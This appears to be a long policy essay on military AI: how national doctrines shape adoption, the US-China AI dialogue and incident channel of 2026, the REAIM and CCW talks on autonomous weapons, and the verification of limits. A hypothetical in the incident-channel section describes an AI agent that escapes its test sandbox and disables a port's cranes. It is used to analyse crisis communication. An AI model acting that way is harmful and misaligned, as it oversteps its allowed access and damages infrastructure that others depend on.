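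Jamming then created a need for AI. An operator guides an attack drone by radio and often loses the signal just before impact, when the drone flies low and close to enemy jammers. Engineers therefore added a small computer and image-recognition software to the drone. The operator selects a tank on the screen, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it for the last few hundred metres without a signal. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of successful strikes from 10 or 20 percent to 70 or 80 percent. These figures come largely from developers and soldiers and depend on conditions, but they explain the demand. Because a person chooses the target, such a drone is not an autonomous weapon system in the usual sense, though letting the software choose as well would be a fairly small technical step.

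The Ukrainian government also gave front-line units more say in purchasing. Units earn points for strikes they can prove with video, and spend the points on drones in an online market. A design that stops working against new jammers loses customers within weeks. The PLA's published requests can also move fast, but headquarters or research institutes usually decide what to ask for.

Foreign companies supplied much of what Ukraine needed. Its forces used software from Palantir, an American data company, to combine commercial satellite images with secret intelligence, including during the liberation of Kherson in 2022. The chips in Ukraine's guided drones were ordinary commercial products, as were some of the chips in Russia's. In June 2025 Ukrainian intelligence reported finding an Nvidia computer module in a Russian attack drone that could search for targets by itself.

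Ukraine is a serious counterexample to the claim that states fit AI to old doctrine. It suggests that doctrine matters most in peacetime, when plans are hard to prove wrong. Russia had the same battlefield evidence and also adapted, but more slowly.

### France, Britain and India

French governments have sought strategic autonomy, the ability to act without depending on the United States, since President Charles de Gaulle took France out of NATO's military command in 1966. In 2024 the defence ministry created AMIAD, an agency for military AI, which has since signed a framework agreement with Mistral, France's leading AI developer. According to Grantland and colleagues, the forces will use Mistral's models first in areas such as maritime surveillance. France plans to spend €2 billion on defence AI by 2030. Even so, AMIAD bought its supercomputer from Orange, a French company, and Hewlett Packard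 Enterprise, an American one, rather than from the French manufacturer Atos.

British planners assume that their forces will fight beside allies, especially the Americans. The Strategic Defence Review of 2025 called for a "NATO first" policy and a Digital Targeting Web, due in 2027, to connect any suitable sensor to any suitable weapon. Britain, Australia and the United States had already tested the idea in April 2023, when they flew a mixed group of drones, exchanged AI models and retrained them in flight. Britain has also made Palantir a major supplier. Buying the software that American forces use is an advantage for a government that values working with them, though a French official might see it as a weakness.

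India has avoided formal alliances since independence, wants to make more of its own weapons, and guards long, disputed borders with Pakistan and China. In 2022 its defence ministry presented 75 AI products developed in India. The army's Silent Sentry, a camera robot that runs on rails along a border fence to look for intruders, fits these priorities closely. But self-reliance influences what India develops more than what it is willing to use in a crisis, as it also used Israeli-designed attack drones in the fighting of May 2025.

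### Where states differ and where they converge

If doctrine shapes AI, states with access to similar technology should build different things. The six countries partly do.

| State | Inherited doctrine | Programme that fits it | Evidence that fits less well |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Defeat a stronger enemy by disrupting its information systems | AI to detect submarines and track satellites | Requests for American chips despite the goal of self-reliance |
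| Russia | Massed fire and jamming | Bylina and Groza | A drone branch created soon after Ukraine's |
| Ukraine | Soviet-style artillery and central command | Delta, in so far as it directs artillery | Front-line units that choose their own drones |
| France | Strategic autonomy | Mistral's models for the armed forces | A supercomputer from a partly American team |
| Britain | Fighting beside allies | Digital Targeting Web | Countries outside its alliances want similar networks |
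| India | Self-reliance and border defence | Silent Sentry | Israeli attack drones |

Geography could explain several of these differences without doctrine. Any government facing American submarines would want to detect them, and any country with a long disputed border would want to watch it. France and Britain make a better comparison because they have similar wealth and populations, own nuclear weapons, belong to NATO and worry about Russia. Both want AI for intelligence and targeting, but France prefers a French supplier and Britain an American one. Commercial interests may contribute, since France has a national AI company, Mistral, to promote, while Britain's best-known laboratory, DeepMind, belongs to Google. But France has preferred independent suppliers since decades before Mistral existed, so doctrine probably explains much of the difference.

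The tools are much more alike. Most of these militaries want software that combines data from many sensors, recognises targets and suggests what to do next. They also want cheap drones and large language models. The Belfer Center's researchers observe that even the published principles of the United States, Britain and India resemble one another.

Imitation explains some of this similarity. Russia and the United States reorganised their drone forces after seeing what drones did in Ukraine, and one Chinese tender asked for AI to translate Ukrainian documents, which suggests that the PLA is studying the war closely. Commercial supply explains more of the similarity in the underlying technology. Few governments can afford to train an advanced general-purpose model, so most adapt what companies sell or release for free. Some problems also have only a few good solutions. Once Russia and Ukraine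 could both jam radio links, each had a reason to use guidance software or drones trailing a fibre-optic cable, and neither needed to copy the other's doctrine to do so.

Doctrine therefore seems to have the most influence on what a military uses AI to look for, whom it buys from and who controls the result. It has much less influence on how the models work.

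## Talks on military AI in 2026

Diplomats spent much of 2026 debating who controls what military AI does. The American and Chinese presidents discussed AI in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) argued about autonomous weapons in Geneva. The results were mostly promises to keep talking, so small differences in wording matter a good deal.

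### From Beijing to Washington

China and the United States held one round of government talks on AI in May 2024, then no more for two years. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes this as a freeze in direct contact on AI safety. The freeze began to end when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the two presidents had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed future talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements, alongside trade and investment. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists from Stanford's DigiChina, called the promise of the new channels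 uncertain.

The talks began on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Bessent the American one. They mainly discussed trade, but Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that they also covered AI. The Americans proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Lonergan reports that Bessent wanted more transparency between what he called "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers".

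China's commerce ministry described this meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). So trade officials ran the talks, not defence ministries, and neither Bessent nor He commands any forces. Using the trade channel may protect the talks from disputes over Taiwan, since trade was not on the list of talks Beijing cancelled in 2022, but it exposes them to disputes over tariffs and chips.

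Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards the two governments published separate lists of results, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The passages on AI are identical except in a few places, which suggests that negotiators had agreed on a shared text.

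| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" in place of "SI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
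| New channel | "for SI incidents" | "for AI incidents" |

The deadlines differ slightly, so a meeting in October would have met the American one but not the Chinese one. The difference in names is more revealing, because it shows that the White House announced at least one agreement that Beijing did not repeat or follow. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported the White House's announcement that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese government went on calling it AI.

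Chinese officials also emphasised points missing from the American passage. In their summary of the presidents' meeting, they said AI must stay under human control and that the two countries could jointly prevent its "misuse and abuse". Foreign Minister Wang Yi repeated the point about misuse, according to PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Neither government said whether misuse meant crime, cyberattacks by the other state, or both.

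The Chinese list separately says that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought such steps mattered even without a major breakthrough, because the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The Trump administration did not want the groups to grow into anything larger. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

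### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. He also said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Reuters reported that he later said nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

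"Any military decisions" and "major military actions" would lead to very different rules.

| Case | If the rule covers any military decision | If it covers only major actions |
|---|---|---|
| Software orders a missile attack on an air base | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| An officer sends 50 drones into an area, and each chooses its own target | Forbidden, unless the officer's order counts as involvement | Probably allowed, because a person launched the operation |
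| A ship's gun fires automatically at an incoming missile while a sailor watches | Allowed only if watching counts as involvement | Allowed |
| Software recommends a nuclear strike and a president orders it | Allowed | Allowed |

Under the broad rule, the Pentagon might have to redesign weapons that Directive 3000.09 lets it build after a senior review. The narrow rule would restrict almost nothing that either country is known to be planning. Bessent used the word "major" in two of his three descriptions, so he more likely meant the narrow rule. But he was speaking live and does not run the Pentagon, so he may not have intended any distinction. News reports are also ambiguous, with Udinmwen referring to major decisions and the opening of the Reuters story covering AI use in military decisions generally.

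Beijing does not appear to have confirmed either version by early December. The official Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions. It reports that Xi said the two countries should work together on AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's account, but Xinhua presents it as something Xi urged and reports no reply from Trump. In 2024, by contrast, both governments published the promise about nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi made in Lima.

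Xi may well have agreed in private. China had already told the CCW in 2021 that people should control weapons, so he would have conceded little by repeating it. But after the disagreement over "super intelligence", an American official's description is weak evidence of what China has accepted. Until Chinese officials publish similar words, Bessent's statement is mainly evidence of how the Trump administration understood the conversation.

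It is also unclear whether the AI exchange promised for November took place. Vice Premier He and Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke by video on 6 November, but the Chinese summary, Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), reports Chinese complaints about new American trade restrictions and does not mention AI. Neither government seems to have announced a separate AI meeting by early December. Officials may have met quietly, decided that the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen was enough, or simply missed the date, which would mean they failed to keep one of their easiest promises.

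Vladimir Putin was in Shenzhen too, and on 19 November the leaders of China, Russia and the United States held their first three-way meeting and issued a declaration on peace. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. summit a landmark to go down in history* (2026), Wang Yi called the meeting historic but did not mention AI when describing the results. Two days later in Geneva, American and Russian diplomats took the same side in an argument about autonomous weapons.

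### The declaration at A Coruña

Spain hosted the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña in February 2026. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its declaration, including Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. The United States and China did not. At the previous summit, in Seoul, 61 of 96 countries endorsed that summit's text, so the share fell from 64 percent to 41 percent.

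The declaration contains twenty non-binding principles. Governments that endorse it affirm that humans are responsible for AI weapons, and promise clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. They also agree to share information about how they oversee military AI, where their security allows. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies than before. American politics also mattered, because the Biden administration had helped build support for such texts, while Trump's officials distrusted international rules on AI in general.

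The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did. That fear is just as strong in an assurance game, which better information can solve. The A Coruña principles would provide a little such information, but only about the countries that endorsed them, so a Dutch planner worried about Russia would learn nothing new about Russian weapons.

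### The Geneva conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for their Seventh Review Conference. Most participating governments thought the laws of war were not designed for machines that choose targets, according to Jurist, a legal news service. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort to start negotiating a binding protocol. Halfway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that either firmly supported a binding agreement or had only declined to rule one out.

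The 98 supporters could not start the negotiations because the CCW's 128 members decide by consensus. The conference president proposes a text and asks whether anyone objects. Members can adopt a text that many of them dislike, as long as nobody objects. A single objection forces the president to change the text or drop it, so the result is usually limited to what the most reluctant government will tolerate.

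The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. This is partly true, since the law forbids deliberate attacks on civilians with any weapon, however an army chooses its targets. But it does not specify how much a commander must know about a target that software will select hours later, and supporters of a treaty want to settle this. In an earlier paper, Russia also said that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, which suggests that its objection was not purely legal.

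China's position is less clear. In a 2022 paper to the CCW, it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable types, but it defined the unacceptable ones about as narrowly as it had in 2018, so banning them would restrict China very little. Jurist names only the United States and Russia among the major powers that opposed a treaty mandate. Because those two countries objected, China did not have to show whether it would accept a ban on weapons it might build.

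The members agreed on a compromise on 21 November. Their group of government experts will "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. This goes slightly further than the group's previous task of drafting elements of an instrument. The talks will therefore run past 2026, the year by which the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for a treaty.

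Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that members had not agreed to negotiate binding rules at once, and Stop Killer Robots said the mandate was diluted. The critics are right about the legal effect, since no army has to do anything differently. Thöni's view is easier to defend if it refers to the negotiating process. Drafting full articles will force governments to say which weapons they want to keep, and because the legal form is undecided, an American or Russian diplomat may accept language in a draft without yet deciding whether it binds anyone. But this also lets a government negotiate for two years with no intention of accepting a binding result.

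Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one outside the CCW. Campaigners and sympathetic governments did this for anti-personnel mines in the 1990s and cluster munitions in the 2000s, and the United States, Russia and China did not join the resulting treaties. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could be much stricter than anything the CCW produces and might make such weapons less acceptable, but it would not directly bind the countries with the largest programmes.

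### How the incident channel might work

The AI incident channel could affect American and Chinese behaviour sooner than a treaty could, but each government has published only one sentence about it. Neither has defined an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

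Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that finds weaknesses in software. Its engineers think the agent is confined to a simulation, but a configuration error has given it access to the internet. The agent breaks into the computers that direct cranes at a large Chinese port that also supplies the Chinese navy, and the cranes stop.

1. **Noticing the incident.** The port's technicians see the failure within minutes and trace the traffic to computers rented from an American cloud company. They cannot tell whether criminals, American spies or an accident caused it. The American government may know nothing at this point. The company's engineers have to notice the error, and its managers then have to decide whether to report it, probably after talking to lawyers.
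2. **Deciding whether it qualifies.** The American proposal in New York was for incidents that threaten national security. An official in Washington might see an embarrassing commercial accident, while one in Beijing sees an attack on a port that the navy needs. If each government decides for itself, the one that caused the trouble can always decide that the incident is too small to report.
3. **Making the call.** Bessent and He led the talks that produced the channel, but neither of their offices runs cyber defences. Suppose the Treasury calls He's staff. They would have to pass the message to China's cyber officials and probably to the military, while the Treasury got its facts from the company and the intelligence agencies. A drone boat colliding with a Chinese ship would be simpler in one respect, since the two navies already have encounter rules and the defence ministries have a telephone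 link. But a call about the boat on both lines might produce two different explanations.
4. **Choosing what to disclose.** The Americans could safely say that the intrusion was unintended, when it began, and that the company has shut the agent down. They would be more reluctant to describe the flaw the agent used, because Chinese hackers might use it against American ports. The company would want to hide details of its model from competitors, and intelligence officials might not want to confirm how much they know about the port.
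5. **Checking the story.** Chinese technicians can compare the times and internet addresses they receive with their own records, and see whether the intrusion stops when the Americans say it will. They cannot confirm that it was an accident. A spy agency could use the same agent, switch it off when caught, and blame a careless company.
6. **Deciding how to respond.** While the technicians work, Chinese leaders have to choose whether to wait, complain in public or retaliate. They may have only a few hours if other ports begin to fail.

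The Americans could make their story more credible by giving China a full list of the computers the agent entered, including any that Chinese technicians had not found. An honest government would lose little by doing this, while one that was spying would lose hidden access it had worked to gain. Officials in the two countries could agree in advance that a standard notice would include such a list, along with the time, the type of system and a contact who can answer technical questions.

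A channel also changes how officials interpret silence. Suppose Chinese officials think an accident and an attack are equally likely. They expect an American warning within a day in only 60 percent of accidents, because companies can be slow to report them. They also expect a false warning in 10 percent of attacks, meant to disguise the attack as an accident. If a warning arrives, the probability of an accident rises from 50 percent to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.05), or about 86 percent. If none arrives, it falls to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.45), or about 31 percent. So if a company took two days to tell Washington about a real accident, the accident would look more like an attack.

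If Chinese officials thought that American attackers would lie 40 percent of the time, a warning would raise their estimate of the probability of an accident only to 60 percent. Nobody knows the true figures, and they would vary with the state of relations. In November Bessent said that American laboratories needed to stay ahead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An American official with that view might give little weight to a Chinese claim that a similar intrusion was an accident.

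This gives both governments a reason to send a short early notice before they understand the cause. The notice could say only that a system may have behaved unexpectedly and that more information will follow. Officials will be more willing to send one if they have practised on minor incidents and seen that the other side does not use every admission for propaganda. Kelly and colleagues similarly argue for a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. The two governments could start by naming an office on each side and holding a test call, which would not require them to reveal anything about a model.

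### How much the 2026 talks changed

On the four-level scale, most of the 2026 results rank no higher than communication, and some are still only announcements.

| Result in 2026 | Effect by early December | What would show a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| May agreement to hold AI talks | Communication: officials met in September | Talks that continue through a serious quarrel |
| September AI dialogue | None confirmed since its creation | A dated meeting that both governments report |
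| AI incident channel | None known | A test call, then a notice about a real incident |
| Planned military memorandum on crisis communication | Communication: officers met in November | A signed text, and calls that both sides answer in a crisis |
| Shenzhen understanding on human involvement | None known | Matching Chinese words, or a new rule in either military |
| A Coruña declaration | Communication among the states that endorsed it | New national rules, or a redesigned weapon |
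| CCW mandate for 2027 and 2028 | Communication: two more years of talks | A limit that the United States, Russia or China adopts |

The military memorandum may prove more useful than the AI dialogue, although it received less attention. It involves the people who would handle a collision or a stray missile, and the two militaries were still meeting in November. The memorandum can help even if its text doesn't mention AI, because a commander can use a quick explanation of a drone's behaviour whether a person or a program was steering.

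The Shenzhen understanding could have the largest effect on American doctrine, because Hegseth's overdue update to Directive 3000.09 gives the Pentagon an early chance to write it into a rule. If the new version requires a person to approve each lethal attack, it will go further than the 2023 directive, though Congress might be the reason. If it keeps the 2023 standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", officials could still say that it complies with the narrow version of what Trump and Xi agreed. China has published no comparable directive, so outsiders might not see even a real change in its rules.

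## Can diplomacy change the incentives? The positions in 2025 and 2026

Specialists disagree about whether the American and Chinese militaries would want, buy or build anything different if their governments kept every promise they made in 2026. Under those promises, the governments would talk about AI regularly, answer each other's calls about incidents, and involve a person in major military decisions. The specialists' answers depend mostly on what they think drives the competition.

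### Rivalry governs

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control is self-defeating because rivals that badly need an agreement are too hostile to make a good one, while states friendly enough to agree have little need of it. The political scientist John Mearsheimer similarly holds that international institutions reflect the balance of power and have almost no independent effect. If they are right, diplomats mostly record decisions governments have already made.

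Nuclear policy in 2026 gives this view some support. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February without a successor. Governments have invested in deterrence instead, with a new American missile defence and a larger French arsenal. Leaders also talk about AI as Gray would expect. Asked in 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development, US Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (quoted in Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026).

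A government can also use talks to gain time. One that is behind may propose limits while it catches up, and one that is ahead may prolong the talks while it extends its lead. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) finds contradictions on both sides. Washington wants to discuss shared risks but keeps adding sanctions and export controls, while Beijing asks for serious technical talks but has not published an agenda for them. Either government could be stalling, but disagreement among its ministries would produce much the same behavior.

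Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each country. Whether they are right depends on the payoffs, particularly on whether either government expects winning to bring a permanent lead. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", which Lonergan quotes, suggests that he expects one. But leaders can change their minds about what winning is worth, as Gorbachev did.

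Gray's view is hard to test, because almost any agreement can be explained afterwards as serving somebody's interests, so a fair test has to be set in advance. It would count against his view if a government gave up an AI weapon that its planners still wanted and could afford, in return for a rival doing the same, and kept to the agreement after relations worsened. No agreement reached in 2026 comes close to meeting this test.

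### Fewer accidents, the same rivalry

Lonergan accepts that the rivalry will continue, but still thinks confidence-building measures (CBMs) can be useful. Both governments see AI as a source of military advantage and of danger, and CBMs address only the danger. CNAS (2026) made a similar argument in May. It expected the two countries to remain "fierce rivals" and thought talks could at best prevent AI from causing crises, or help leaders stop a crisis from becoming a war.

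Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre had made the case for confidence-building measures (CBMs) in a 2021 study for CNAS. They called fears of an AI arms race overblown and compared military AI to the routine adoption of computers. The Pentagon's plans for autonomous warfare make that comparison less convincing now. But their case for CBMs never depended on it, since two militaries can blunder into a war however fast they are arming.

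Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief from 2021 to 2023, made eight proposals in his exchange of essays with Xiao, which Brookings, a Washington think tank, published in 2025. The two countries would agree on a list of types of AI failure and on which AI-enabled actions count as dangerous. They would describe to each other how they test military AI, without sharing code, and give notice of exercises with drone swarms. They would have standard procedures for explaining unintended effects. In routine encounters at sea or in the air, a person would have to authorise any use of weapons. Each side would also promise not to use AI to fake official messages or to interfere with the other's nuclear command systems.

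Two participants in the same unofficial dialogue added to this list in September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wanted a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without a shared definition, the two governments could use the phrase to mean different amounts of machine autonomy. Something like this may have happened in Shenzhen two months later. Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas.

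Sceptics answer that such measures fail when people need them most. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points to the Chinese officials who refused American calls about the balloon in February 2023. She argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until top leaders have chosen a response, which may take days. A clash between two automated cyber systems could be over in minutes. It's also unclear who should place such a call. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, neither country has an institution clearly in charge of judging the risks of advanced AI, and several agencies on each side have a claim to the job.

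Supporters can reply that governments could settle some of this beforehand. Xiao suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. If leaders had already authorised those contacts to send a short first notice, nobody would have to seek permission during a crisis. This answers Freeman's objection well, but only if Chinese leaders are willing to delegate that much, and their past behaviour suggests they would find it difficult.

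Two predictions that follow from the argument for CBMs could prove wrong. The measures would have failed at their main purpose if American and Chinese drones had just as many dangerous encounters per mission after several years of notices and calls. And if either government cancelled a weapon because of what it learned from those notices, CBMs would have changed the competition more than Lonergan expects.

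### How much caution militaries supply themselves

Diplomats have less to do if armed forces are already wary of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) gives reasons to think they may be, at least with nuclear weapons. There is no large set of real nuclear attacks on which to train a warning system, so engineers would have to use simulated ones, and nobody could be sure how the system would handle a real attack. Commanders want weapons that work, and leaders want to control nuclear weapons themselves, so this uncertainty gives both a reason to keep AI away from launch decisions.

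Horowitz expects this caution to vary over time, in three stages.

1. People trust a new technology too much. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft partly because they relied on the system's mistaken identification.
2. After some failures, people trust the technology less than it deserves. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though better ones were available.
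3. With experience, people's expectations come to match what the technology can do.

The first stage is the most dangerous, because an officer may accept a false warning of attack. The danger in the second is that an officer might ignore a program that has correctly identified a warning as false.

Horowitz also expects some countries to be more cautious than others. A state that is confident it could retaliate after any nuclear attack has little reason to accept the risks of automation, but one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in a first strike has more reason to do so. He names Russia, North Korea and Pakistan as countries that might be tempted to automate. Autocrats may also want software to replace soldiers who could disobey an order to launch.

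If this is right, American and Chinese diplomats need not work very hard to keep people in charge of launches, as long as both countries feel secure. Diplomacy matters more with states that feel vulnerable, but Horowitz notes that those states may be the least willing to sign an agreement. A pledge about AI would not remove their fear. Limits on missile defences, or on hunting the submarines that carry nuclear missiles, might do more to keep people in control, even if they never mentioned AI. But current policy is moving away from such limits. The United States is planning a large missile defence, and the Chinese military is asking for AI to find submarines.

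Horowitz admits there is too little evidence to settle the matter. His argument is also much weaker for conventional weapons. A Ukrainian unit loses little if a cheap guided drone fails, but it may lose soldiers if it waits for a better one. Hegseth's demand for rapid access to the newest models looks more like the overconfident first stage than caution. Military caution may therefore reduce the need for diplomacy about nuclear uses of AI, but much would remain to discuss about drones.

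### Whether trust has to come first

In the 2025 exchange, Kahl recommended steps that the two governments would be unlikely to regret, whatever happened to their relations. Xiao replied that any CBM on AI would require the governments to get past the security dilemma, and called rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward". Taken literally, this is circular, because rivals need CBMs only when they lack confidence in each other. *Trust by Design?* (2025), a policy brief, instead treats CBMs as necessary for building trust. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued before the September talks that self-interest was required, not trust.

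The historical record supports the Americans' view on this point. American and Soviet admirals did not trust each other when their countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, and India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of nuclear sites even in years when they fought.

Xiao's point is stronger if it applies to some measures more than others. A shared glossary reveals almost nothing, so even hostile governments could write one. Notice of a drone exercise reveals a little more. Documents about how an army tests its AI might show an enemy where the system fails, and Kahl concedes that fear of espionage could stop one or both sides from joining such an arrangement. Negotiators could therefore begin with measures that need little trust and see whether compliance makes the others easier.

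Xiao's 2026 article is closer to this approach. Xiao argues for practical cooperation despite distrust, beginning with emergency contacts, but still asks both sides to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The United States tightened its chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, and the two presidents still reached an understanding, if Bessent's account is right. That would suggest that such an understanding requires fairly little trust.

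### What contact can teach

Some supporters of regular talks hope they will do more than reduce accidents. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argued in the Brookings exchange that unofficial dialogues can gradually build expertise and agreement, and lay the groundwork for binding rules. Kelly and colleagues argue more modestly for a habit of talking before the first crisis, but that habit could also change what officers and experts think their countries need.

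The best argument for unofficial dialogue is that leaders can only adopt ideas that somebody has already worked out. When Gorbachev wanted a less threatening army, he could draw on years of discussions between Soviet and Western researchers. Brookings and Tsinghua have run their dialogue since October 2019, so a future American or Chinese leader who wanted restraint would find some proposals ready. Their dialogue began five years before Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear weapons, but there is no public record that either president got the idea from it, and the American, British and French governments had already published a similar commitment in 2022.

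The analogy with Soviet physicists has a weakness, which Xiao calls the "expertise-authority gap". The people who know the most about advanced AI are in companies and universities, while officials make the decisions. Several of the Soviet scientists who met Americans also advised their own government on weapons. A Chinese professor of international relations may have much less influence on what the military orders from a software supplier.

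Contact between rival militaries can also increase demand for military AI. An officer who learns how well a rival's targeting software works may ask for the same capability at home.

Supporters could answer by inviting engineers and serving officers, who would bring more knowledge and influence than another group of professors. Xiao wants them to meet online or in third countries, because researchers worry that taking part could make it harder for them to travel later. Such meetings are cheap, so they would be worthwhile even if they rarely changed anyone's mind. If officers who took part later wrote the same manuals and asked for the same weapons as those who stayed at home, that would suggest the meetings do not change doctrine.

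### Only binding limits

In a prisoner's dilemma, better information won't stop either government from racing, so stopping them requires making racing less attractive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban very large training runs. Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors would check. If the inspectors could not confirm compliance, an international council could have the chips switched off remotely.

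The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, wants enforceable restrictions on AI in weapons so that neither the Pentagon nor Silicon Valley decides alone how the military uses AI.

Supporters of binding rules also worry that voluntary ones do harm. A government that has endorsed a list of principles can tell its voters that it has dealt with the problem, and can present an AI weapon as responsible because it followed them. Stop Killer Robots made roughly this complaint about the American declaration of 2023. But *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, shows that support for voluntary rules is weakening too, since far fewer countries endorsed the latest summit text than the one before. One might expect the major powers to keep signing such texts if they were a comfortable substitute for a treaty.

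The hardest objection to a treaty is that the countries with the largest programmes won't join. Campaigners often reply that a treaty can influence states outside it, and point out that the United States used almost no anti-personnel mines after 1991. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because American use fell before the treaty banning these mines was agreed in 1997. The United States also sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they feared Russia.

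The nuclear withdrawals of 1991 also count against the claim that only verified limits change what states do. In September of that year, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from ground forces, surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Neither signed a treaty or accepted inspections, yet both countries withdrew thousands of weapons. The circumstances were unusual, since the Soviet Union was collapsing and both governments wanted its weapons somewhere safe. American officials later doubted that Russia had kept all its promises, and there were no inspectors to check. A similar unverified exchange between Washington and Beijing over AI weapons, in ordinary times, would be much stronger evidence that unverified limits can change what states do.

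### What inspectors could check

The case for binding limits depends on verification. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expected verification to improve only from "very limited" to "limited".

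| | What outsiders can check now | What more work might allow | What remains hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | How many the leading companies sell, and who owns most of them | Following every new chip from the factory to a data centre | Finding chips whose owners are unknown |
| Data centres | The location and approximate size of large sites | Comparing what operators declare with what their chips do | Finding small or hidden sites |
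| Deployed weapons | Many of the numbers, types and bases | A few narrow rules, if owners cooperate | Whether a person or a program chose the target |

Chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all advanced chips, three firms supply the fast memory they need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the essential machines. Existing chips are harder to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but its search for large data centres found the buildings housing only about 15 percent of the 20.2 million, though intelligence agencies could surely find more.

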